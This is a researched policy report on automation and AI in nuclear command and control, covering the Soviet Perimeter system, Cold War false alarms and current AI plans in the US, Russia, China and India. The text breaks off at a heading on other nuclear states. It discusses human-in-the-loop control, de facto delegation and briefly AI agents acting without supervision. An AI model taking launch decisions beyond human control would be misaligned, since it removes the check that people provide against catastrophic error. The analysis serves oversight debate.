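# From AI Decision Support to Autonomy in Nuclear Weapons and Command Systems

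## What does nuclear command and control do, and what would autonomy in it mean?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. It extends from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines to crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers. The American version has about 250 systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Many date from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is now replacing them. The Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and replacement together to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

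The replacement coincides with rapid progress in artificial intelligence, which military planners want to use. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, expects AI to speed up human decisions. Governments also say that a human will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024. These positions are compatible, but a leader who has only a few minutes to act on a machine's warning and choose from a machine's list of options has a smaller part in the decision than governments suggest. Further automation could remove the leader altogether. How likely that is depends first on what NC3 does and how fast it has to do it.

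### The five functions

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official handbook, lists five functions of nuclear command and control. Force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. Planning produces and revises the plans for using them. Situation monitoring gathers and assesses information on friendly and hostile forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making covers the review and consultation when leaders consider using nuclear weapons. Force direction carries out the decision, whether the order is to launch, to stop or to disable a weapon.

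*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) points out that these seemingly separate functions would overlap in a crisis, because the same people would be short of time and reconciling conflicting reports. The functions differ in how much time they leave for correcting a mistake. A badly scheduled overhaul can be fixed the following week, while a mistaken reading of a radar signal can reach the president within minutes.

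Other nuclear states perform the same functions with different systems. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, China has a simpler system with less Cold War hardware to retrofit, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan have less infrastructure and keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises the worry that a single strike could disable either country's whole system.

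### From a warning to a launch

Suppose an adversary launches intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States. The missiles will arrive in less than thirty minutes. Infrared satellites detect the launch within minutes, and ground radars then track the missiles through the middle of their flight.

The Department of Defense divides the handling of such a warning into four steps. In surveillance, sensors around the world detect and report the event. In correlation, those reports are compared with one another and with intelligence on other activity that looks hostile. In the warning step, staff read automated displays and contact the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. In the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The department wants two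 independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, because a fault that causes a false reading in one will seldom cause one in the other.

The assessment then goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes a sequence of such conferences: one to assess early data, another to coordinate a response once the signs of a launch grow stronger, and a final one to oversee the sending of orders. People can stop the process between conferences. In 1979, for example, a training tape error at NORAD led to a threat assessment conference that did not escalate to a missile attack conference.

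Only the US president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses among options, some prepared in advance and some adapted to the crisis. The command centre in the Pentagon, working with Strategic Command, turns the choice into a short encrypted order called an emergency action message. It transmits the message over several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio from aircraft, which reaches submarines under water. The crews must receive, decode, validate and authenticate the message, and unlock the weapon if it has an electronic lock. No crew member can complete the procedure alone. Unlike a bomber, a missile cannot turn back after launch.

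All of this has to fit into the warning time, which Hays gives as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. Detection, radar confirmation, assessment and conferencing take up the first part. Transmission, authentication and launch procedures take up the last part, because missiles in silos have to launch before the enemy's warheads hit them. The president has only the time in between to decide. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that timelines compress to "mere minutes" in such cases, but that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises. Most of the argument for automation rests on the short timelines, because a leader with a week to think has little use for machine speed at the moment of decision.

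### Why the minutes matter

The president has to choose within those minutes only if the plan is to launch after sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive, which is called launch on warning. Hays describes two alternatives, responding after the first detonations or waiting until the whole attack is over. American plans contain elements of all three options, and the United States deliberately does not publish which it would follow.

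A state can tolerate waiting if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land provide much of this capability because they are hard for an enemy to find. But a surviving submarine cannot act on an order it never receives, so a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's ability to retaliate, may target leaders and command links as well as missiles and bombers.

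Strategic stability means that no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first. (Some writers use the term more broadly to mean the absence of war between nuclear states.) Stability depends heavily on each side's confidence that its forces and command system would survive an attack. A state that loses that confidence has more reason to launch early.

### Always and never

Any nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never go off otherwise, whether through accident, error or an unauthorised act. American officials call this the always/never rule, and its two halves positive and negative control.

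These demands conflict. If a system requires two kinds of sensor to agree before anyone acts, it will stop some false alarms, but it may also delay the response to a real attack that has already blinded one of the sensors. If crews must complete a long authentication procedure, it is harder for an impostor to give a false order, but also harder for a president whose communications are failing to give a real one. Designers can only choose where to place the delays and the people, because they cannot remove the conflict.

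Automation changes that choice. A machine that relays a launch order after the leadership has died makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that no attack was under way. Automation can also serve "never", as do the electronic locks on American weapons, known as permissive action links. Hays thinks AI could strengthen both "always" and "never" by checking that orders are authentic and detecting anomalies. He also notes that engineers designed the locks to slow the process down, and that AI tuned for speed could reduce this useful delay.

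The military finds one side of the rule easier to express in numbers. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a June 2020 US Strategic Command instruction under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, by the institute's director (Hayes, 2026), explains how the command tests reliability. The armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every necessary action within the time limit. For one set of radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos, 99 per cent connectivity counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable.

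War planners also calculate the probability that a weapon arrives at its target. The Department of Defense handbook has it as a product:

probability of arrival = weapon system reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate

The three factors are the chances that the weapon works, survives an enemy strike before launch, and gets through the defences. Hayes objects that the calculation assumes a valid order, so the product would not fall if a mistaken order became more likely. He fears that the figures make commanders, and above all presidents, too confident that nuclear operations will go as planned. The Pentagon runs a separate programme for the safety and control of the weapons, so the gap is in the planning figures, not in everything the military checks. Even so, such figures could make automation look better than it is, because they would reflect faster execution but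 not a greater risk of wrongful launch.

### Kinds of automation

NC3 has contained automation from the start. In the 1950s the United States built SAGE, an air defence network whose large computers processed radar data and guided interceptors towards bombers. The early-warning radars that followed used automated signal processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns, and by the 1970s satellites recognised the infrared signature of a missile plume without human help. These systems were rule-based, with engineers specifying in advance what should count as a missile. Other engineers can inspect and test such rules, but the rules fail when something happens that their writers did not foresee.

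In machine learning, developers give software many examples, and it adjusts its internal parameters until it sorts them correctly. The trained software can detect patterns that nobody could have written down as a rule. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with such algorithms to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. Training software for nuclear warning is difficult because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. Developers must rely on test launches and simulations, and an adversary might tamper with the training data. It is also hard to define what would prove that the software works. Hays describes a strict certification process that the United States uses to satisfy itself that a core NC3 system will perform exactly as intended. He treats it as an open question how that assurance could extend to AI tools that combine data or support decisions.

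Large language models (LLMs) are machine-learning systems trained on very large amounts of text. They generate text such as a summary of intelligence reports, an account of what an adversary probably intends, or a recommendation, so they can do some of the work of planners and advisers, which older automation barely touched. In September 2025, Shanahan judged them too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Developers have released much stronger models since then, which matters more for his objection about brittleness than for the one about opacity. He also sees a danger in AI agents, which operate software and take the initiative with little or no supervision, because people will find it harder to specify everything an agent must not do than to give it a task.

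### From decision support to autonomy

The possible uses of these technologies form a series of steps, each of which leaves less for a person to do.

1. Data filtering. Software sorts sensor readings, images and intercepted messages, and sets aside what looks irrelevant. People interpret the rest.
2. Threat assessment. Software combines the sources and estimates whether an attack is in progress. A commander accepts or rejects the estimate.
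3. Option ranking. Software updates target lists, models the adversary's likely reactions and puts the possible responses in order. A leader chooses.
4. Pre-authorised response. Leaders decide beforehand that forces will respond in a set way if certain conditions hold. A machine determines whether they hold and starts the response, perhaps with a person able to stop it.
5. Launch without a human. A machine judges the situation, selects a response and carries it out, and nobody is in a position to intervene.

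Decision-support software gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes or ranks options, for a human who decides. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter American NC3 mainly in warning and decision support, and secondarily in targeting, and they stress that the three are closely connected. For example, a warning system detects a launch, decision-support software analyses the trajectory, and targeting software reorders the targets to match. An error in detection would carry through to targeting, where it would look like an established fact.

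Autonomy is a system's ability, once switched on, to select and carry out an action without further human intervention. It starts with pre-authorised response, although advance instructions alone do not amount to autonomy. A British prime minister writes letters telling the captains of the Trident submarines what to do if all communications fail, but a captain who opens one can still look for evidence that the country has survived. A machine following advance instructions checks only the conditions its designers gave it. The Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, which was meant to pass on launch authority if an attack cut off the leadership, came close to being such a machine with Cold War electronics.

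With a human in the loop, a system acts only if a person actively approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. In a nuclear attack, the person is quite likely to do nothing, because they may be dead, out of contact or still undecided. In that case, only the system with a human on the loop would launch.

American policy requires a human in the loop, but official texts differ in which steps they cover. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review applied the requirement to all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision, which appears to include warning and assessment. Congress's policy statement on AI in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 is narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service, it concerns the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle of "positive human actions"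 in carrying out the president's decision. Software that influenced the decision beforehand could fully comply with that statement.

De facto delegation occurs when a human formally decides but in practice has neither the time nor the grounds to depart from the machine's output. It can arise during threat assessment or option ranking, even with a human in the loop throughout and no change in the law. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it more likely, as does the loss of independent evidence. A commander who sees separate satellite and radar reports can compare them, but one who sees only a single probability from software that has merged the two has much less evidence for judging whether it is right. Assessing human control therefore requires asking both whether a person must authorize a launch and whether that person could find out in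 time that the machine was wrong.

Worse relations between the great powers, more capable AI, and weaker arms control could, separately or together, push a state from decision support towards autonomy. The kind of evidence differs for each.

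## Has any state automated nuclear launch before?

As far as outsiders know, no state has given a machine the whole decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a system its engineers devised in the 1970s and tested in 1984. It could send a launch order to missiles across the country after the leadership was dead, without help from the crews at the silos. The process from sensor readings to launch order included a few officers in a bunker, and specialists still disagree about how much those officers had to decide.

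### Why Soviet planners wanted it

Perimeter grew out of a Soviet decision to absorb an attack before retaliating. A high-level commission recommended this in the second half of the 1960s, when rival missile designers were arguing over how the country should use its missiles. Podvig (2025) recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike, so many Soviet missiles would survive. The Soviet Union also had no radars far forward of its territory, so its leaders would have learnt of an attack too late to make a considered decision before the warheads landed.

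The plan was vulnerable because an attack on the leadership in Moscow and its communications could leave the surviving missiles without orders. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had served in the first Soviet ICBM division, came to see the "brains" of the nuclear forces as more vulnerable and more important than the rockets, according to journalist David Hoffman's article in West Hawaii Today (2012).

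The plan also relieved Soviet leaders of pressure to act on a doubtful warning. Podvig argues that the Soviet posture as a whole let them wait for positive confirmation of an attack before deciding. In one Soviet document, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but judged that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Others extend the argument to Perimeter itself, reasoning that a general secretary faced with an ambiguous alarm could switch the system on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. The logic is sound, but it is less certain that the Soviets built Perimeter for this reason, since Podvig presents it simply as an answer to a strike on the leadership or its command links. Secrecy fits the reassurance motive better than it fits deterrence. Yarynich told Hoffman that hiding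 such a system was "utter stupidity", since it could deter only an adversary who knew about it. But Soviet officials did not explain even the basic principles of their nuclear command to the United States, so their silence about Perimeter is weak evidence of its purpose.

### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, a duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could use portable terminals to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This command opened the channels through which a launch order could travel and authorised a reserve command post to issue that order under certain conditions, but it did not itself launch any missiles.

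*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. In Blair's account, the General Staff's activating message also contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. The General Staff normally kept these codes to itself so that nobody below it could launch without permission.

The reserve post then had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It relied on sensors to detect the explosions, and popular accounts describe these as measuring radiation, seismic shock and air pressure. A combination of readings is harder to misinterpret than a single reading, since an earthquake shakes the ground without raising the radiation level. Other devices registered whether the links to the General Staff still worked, and the decision stayed with the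 leadership as long as they did.

If the links were down, authority passed to a handful of duty officers in a spherical concrete bunker deep underground. Hoffman told Daily Kos in 2009 that the officers had a checklist of three conditions to be met before they could send the order: advance authorisation, evidence of nuclear explosions, and loss of contact with the leadership.

The launch order would go by low-frequency radio, through a buried antenna, to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carried transmitters instead of warheads. They would launch themselves, fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the order directly to the ICBMs, which would fire without any action by their crews. On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military rehearsed the sequence. A radio station in the Moscow military district sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test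 site, and that rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, forty minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test.

### The officers in the bunker

Blair called Perimeter a doomsday machine. He wrote that it needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. RAND, an American research organisation, also describes the system, which it calls Dead Hand, as automated and as allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. In a discussion following his *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig objected that Blair had mixed up different aspects of the problem. He said that individual missiles could leave their silos without their local crews, but that this did not mean a machine would decide to retaliate.

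Both descriptions could fit the same equipment. Which is more accurate depends on whether the officers could decline to send the order once their checklist was complete, and Podvig acknowledges that the extent of their autonomy is unknown. They still had a decision to make if they could consider whether the whole situation made sense, but their role came close to de facto delegation if they could only confirm the sensor readings.

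A 1985 Central Committee document is strong evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department responsible for military industry, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the leadership would activate in a crisis after notifying the adversary. He would hardly have written this if Perimeter already did this. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the idea had too little support in the leadership and that the command system never operated in such a mode. Hoffman told Daily Kos that planners had intended full automation and then dropped it.

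The Soviet Union feared losing command, so it automated much of the path to launch, but it left people to give the original order. It had the sensors, radio links and rockets to automate more. Podvig does not record the objections to doing so that prevailed, but he reports that the designers worried about unauthorised launch and aimed to make it about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

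The United States responded to the same fear mainly by giving people more authority. According to Blair, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Some American writers have since proposed an automated equivalent.

Even Perimeter's partial automation had a drawback, because a command rocket bypasses the people in an ordinary chain of command who could question a strange order. In the mid-1970s, Podvig reports, a malfunction sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. About thirty centres received it, and all but one recognised the mistake and did not comply. The incident is weak evidence of how the same officers would have treated a launch order, but it does show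 how many people had a chance to question an order on its way down the chain.

Perimeter probably still exists. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was keeping it on alert and modernising it. A 2018 Interfax report, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, also described the system as modernised and quoted Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of the main staff of Russia's missile forces. Neither account establishes whether the officers' role has changed. Podvig thinks the basic Russian procedure has probably stayed the same, but since 2020 Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch as a condition for nuclear use. In 2024 the government widened the condition to cover massive launches of other air and space weapons. The wording may serve only to keep an attacker uncertain about how Russia would respond. If Russia adopted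 launch on warning, it would no longer wait for the explosions that Perimeter's sensors detect, and would depend far more on its early-warning system.

### False alarms in 1979 and 1980

Early-warning systems failed on both sides during the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a full-scale Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says a technician had loaded a training tape into an operational computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the error to routine testing on an overworked system. In either case, the attack looked realistic because people had designed the data that way. The system automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to an official memorandum to President Jimmy Carter reproduced in the National Security Archive's *False Alarm*.

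Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. But the radars and launch-detection satellites showed no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and after about six minutes American leaders decided not to retaliate. UPI (2019) reported that Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the "tremendous danger" of such an error.

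A faulty 47-cent computer chip caused the alarms of May and June 1980. NORAD continuously sent other command centres a message containing the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. The chip randomly inserted the digit 2 into that number. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD had detected nothing, and the displays at different centres did not match, with one later showing 2,020 ICBMs.

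By then, according to a Senate investigation, staff at all the command posts believed the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted about half an hour. Three days later, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Some bomber crews again started their engines, but the president's emergency aircraft stayed where it was, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

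Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memorandum, later described by Time magazine, that automated warning might occasionally mislead but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. His confidence was partly justified, since the crews took only reversible steps. Yet duty officers with direct access to satellite and radar data kept following their checklists because of numbers on a screen. On 6 June, Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other centres had finished their conference.

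### Petrov and the alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the satellite centre south of Moscow. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause of the false alarm. The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields in Montana had lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like the hot gases from a rocket. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. The designers had placed the satellite at an angle that would normally reduce background light,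 but had not foreseen this alignment.

Petrov reported the alarm as false because the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches and he thought a sudden attack unlikely. He also reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He doubted the system because he knew it well. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining its programs, and the military had put it into service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

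The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though many accounts credit him with doing so. He could not launch anything, and his report was an assessment for higher command posts to weigh. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm as far as the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it, and argues that it could have led at most to the preliminary command. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions, which would not have come. This argument depends on the leaders following their procedure, and Podvig acknowledges that the system technically allowed them to launch on warning. Nobody can know what they would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

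Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would have been a poor guide in other cases. The 1979 tape simulated a full-scale attack, so the same reasoning would have made that alarm more convincing. Officers needed independent sensors to show that the computer was wrong.

None of these alarms would have met Perimeter's conditions, because no nuclear weapon exploded and no leadership lost contact with its forces. They are better evidence against letting a machine launch on warning than against a system that waits for detonations. Perimeter could still fail, for example if a nuclear accident coincided with a breakdown in communications. The officers in the bunker would then have to work out what had happened without being able to ask Moscow. RAND lists a false indication from the system among the possible routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

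## What do nuclear-armed states use AI for in nuclear command today?

The documented uses of AI in nuclear command are mostly modest. Software recognises missile launches, merges readings from many sensors, protects networks and predicts when equipment will fail. Nearly all the documentation is American. US officers also want AI to prepare options for the president and to find the safest route for a launch order, but these are still largely aims. For Russia, China and India, outsiders have to rely on plans, contracts, technical papers and press reports, few of which mention nuclear command directly.

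Fielded systems are the strongest evidence of current use, followed by contracts and then officials' speeches. Inferences from what AI could do for a nuclear force are the weakest, and they make up much of the writing on the subject.

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the AI now entering nuclear command systems as narrow, meaning that each tool does one bounded task, such as spotting an anomaly, and cannot apply what it has learnt to another. They list monitoring, detection, translation, predictive maintenance and operator training among the uses. They add that security planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning people can follow and verify. This preference favours older rule-based programs over LLMs.

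### The United States

Early warning has the longest history of automation. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) calls the existing technology semi-automated. Human operators still validate what the rule-based software detects.

NORAD has added a tool called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators previously had to look at separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner report that the combined picture lets operators assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner rely on a 2021 news report, so the current version may differ. Operators can still check satellite data against radar data only if the separate readings remain available to them.

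Golden Dome, President Trump's planned network of satellites and interceptors against missile attack, may bring more software. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, puts its expected cost at $185 billion, with a first capability due by 2028. According to their publicity, Firefly Aerospace and its subsidiary SciTec hope to sell missile-warning products and AI for rapid threat tracking to the project. If the government buys them, the sensors that guide interceptors could also contribute to the warning that reaches the president.

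Strategic Command has been more explicit about planning and intelligence. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said it was developing human-led, AI-enabled decision-support tools. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that a month later he said he would like to give a president options within a couple of minutes of a request, instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to help sort surveillance material and track the state of his forces. He promised that Strategic Command would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

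Two hours of staff work suggests a crisis slower than a missile attack, in which the president has asked for a new plan. Doing that work faster would give staff less time to notice what is wrong with the plan.

In March 2025 Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and remain subordinate to people. He asked for more data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". His wording implies that much of the adoption was still to come. Mishra and Reiner nevertheless see growing momentum, because the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI and referred only to new technology for displaying information and analysing data.

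Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to general intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, gives a similar impression in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, describing nuclear specialists who asked why they should take up AI when they already had so many other problems, including delays to new weapons. Strategic Command may therefore be talking about AI much more than installing it.

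Even so, AI could influence a nuclear decision without entering NC3. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, and analysts could use the same tools to study a nuclear-armed opponent. In December 2024 the Defense Department announced four pilot projects with frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Saalman (2026) reports in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the projects covered 15 uses, including command and control and decision support. The projects were not specifically nuclear, but an analyst could use a conclusion from such a tool in a nuclear briefing.

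Some contractors sell forecasts of what an adversary will do. Rhombus Power, which retired general Stanley McChrystal advises, won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. The New Republic reports that one of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 of them right, or 78 per cent. That rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, because a program that predicted every day that no nuclear war would begin would have been right every time so far but would be useless as a warning.

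The New Republic also found job advertisements for AI work at Strategic Command. General Dynamics wanted an engineer to make command and control less complex, and Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher to integrate AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. Another contractor, DEFCON AI, was hiring an expert to help model the command's "operational decision frameworks". The advertisements are good evidence that contractors expect this work, but they do not show which AI tools, if any, officers on watch use.

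At a 2025 symposium that TWZ attended, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said AI should find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces. Signals might travel in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and he thought no human operator could identify the safest. Such software would not change the order, and crews would still have to authenticate the order when it arrived. The main risk is that a software mistake would delay or lose a genuine order, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never rule.

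Neuman insisted on a human in the loop because nobody can trust the output if the data are corrupt. He said that person's job is to "make sure that the data that’s being transmitted is exactly right". But an operator who cannot compare a hundred routes would struggle to notice that the software has chosen a poor one. Another general at the symposium, Andrew Gebara, said the president would always decide whether to use the weapons. That leaves open how much people would control the steps around that decision.

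Scharre and Depp cite cyber defence as an example of continued progress within NC3. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the symposium that AI could also analyse past data to predict maintenance needs and plan upgrades. Rose presented this as a possibility, but Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among existing uses, so practice may vary between systems. Maintenance software has little to do with the decision to launch, but a fault it missed could still leave commanders without a radar or radio link when they need it.

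The modernisation programme will affect how quickly these plans advance, because machine learning depends on digital data that different systems can share. In the October 2024 speech, published by U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), Cotton said the command was moving old NC3 systems to modern information technology. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites an estimate of $946 billion over ten years for all American nuclear forces. The $154 billion for NC3 is about a sixth of that, and neither figure shows how much will go to AI.

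### Frontier models at the weapons laboratories

The US national laboratories, some of which design and maintain the country's warheads, use OpenAI models. Saalman lists this under stockpile management and security. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons work, published an AI strategy in March 2024. The agency wants to use AI to speed up simulation and design, help discover materials, compare inspection data with computer models and monitor the stockpile. It is also taking part in the Genesis Mission, a White House programme launched in November 2025 to apply AI to fields such as manufacturing, critical materials and fusion.

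The laboratories also study whether AI models pose dangers. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a task force with ten of the Energy Department's laboratories and several government agencies to test advanced models for national security risks, including nuclear and radiological ones. One concern behind such tests is that a model could help someone develop a weapon.

None of this work, as publicly described, puts a frontier model in the chain from sensor to launch order. It could affect command indirectly, because what the laboratories learn about warheads can change estimates of weapon system reliability, which planners use in calculating the probability of arrival. Better estimates would make a war plan more accurate.

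### Russia

Russia plans to use AI in its nuclear forces, but much less is public about what it has fielded. In late December 2025 the Kremlin finalised its armaments programme for 2027–2036. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, which cites the Russian news agency TASS, the programme envisions AI in strategic nuclear forces, communications and command systems, air defence and space. This broad list shows that AI is a priority but gives few details. AI in "strategic nuclear forces" could mean missile guidance, maintenance or command. The Kremlin considers dependence on foreign AI unacceptable but, for now, unavoidable.

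Russia's armed forces have a mixed record with automated command. Riddle's *Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Army* recounts that the army did not rely on automated command systems in its campaigns for two decades after the Soviet collapse, and had a full range of them only by the early 2020s. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) finds that the military no longer prioritises a single comprehensive system and is moving gradually towards software that it needs on the battlefield. Both accounts concern the armed forces in general. The nuclear forces have their own command arrangements, including Perimeter, and may have developed differently.

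The condition of Russia's sensors may matter more than its software. Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* on 28 December 2025 that only one early-warning satellite appeared to be operational, although he later wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet". AI can help interpret a faint signal, but it cannot recover one that no satellite has collected. If the satellites have failed, Russia depends on ground radars, which detect missiles later in flight, and software would have no satellite data to check the radar data against.

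### China

China's official publications describe goals but few mechanisms. A November 2025 white paper lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the nuclear capabilities China is building. Saalman, who reads Chinese-language sources, also draws on a 2024 study by Wood, Stone and Corbett. They expect a nuclear order to go directly from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, to the launch units, and they describe a growing network of radars and satellites. Saalman suggests that AI would help to sift and pass on the data. This is a plausible inference about what the Chinese military would want, but it does not identify a system that does this.

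Contracts are firmer evidence. Saalman reports many contracts collected in a 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy. In 2020 Chinese military units and aerospace institutes ordered software to analyse satellite images and combine data from several sources. Another unit ordered a system for processing text in many languages. The Strategic Support Force reportedly also awarded a contract for an AI-based "early warning platform" to warn of cyber threats, though its name could easily be taken to mean missile warning.

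In research more closely related to nuclear warning, China's air force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which are hard to track because they manoeuvre on the way to their targets. Researchers have also connected an experimental military AI system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. The military uses DeepSeek's AI for non-combat support. None of these reports describes the use of a language model in the nuclear chain of command.

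Chinese technical papers are weak evidence of Chinese practice. Many analyse American systems and summarise Western reports, so a paper on AI-assisted targeting may describe only what its writers think the United States is doing. Saalman argues that such material still influences Chinese research, whether researchers aim to copy American systems or counter them. Other papers discuss what AI could do without claiming that anyone has built it. Saalman's summary lists early-warning platforms and two bombers among the systems into which China has integrated AI functions, but her detailed entry is more cautious and closer to the evidence, saying only that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion".

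The policy papers are more useful as a record of Chinese debate. In 2018 Chen and Zhu, writing for a research centre at Tsinghua University, argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information, but feared it could also expose mobile missile launchers and increase the pressure to strike first. Lu, a specialist in cyberspace governance, warned in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency. The papers show that Chinese experts know the objections, but not whether the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, has acted on them.

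### India

India publishes even less. Saalman notes that a July 2022 report on military AI from India's Department of Defence Production covers command, surveillance, autonomous systems and logistics but never uses the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons with her.

For India, the clearest evidence concerns manufacturing. In February 2025 the director of India's Defence Research and Development Laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. The navy may also be adding AI to a system that monitors propulsion, electricity and damage on its next warships, some of them nuclear vessels. Neither use gives AI a role in warning or in authorising an attack. A Political Council chaired by the prime minister holds the power to authorise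 one.

### The other nuclear states

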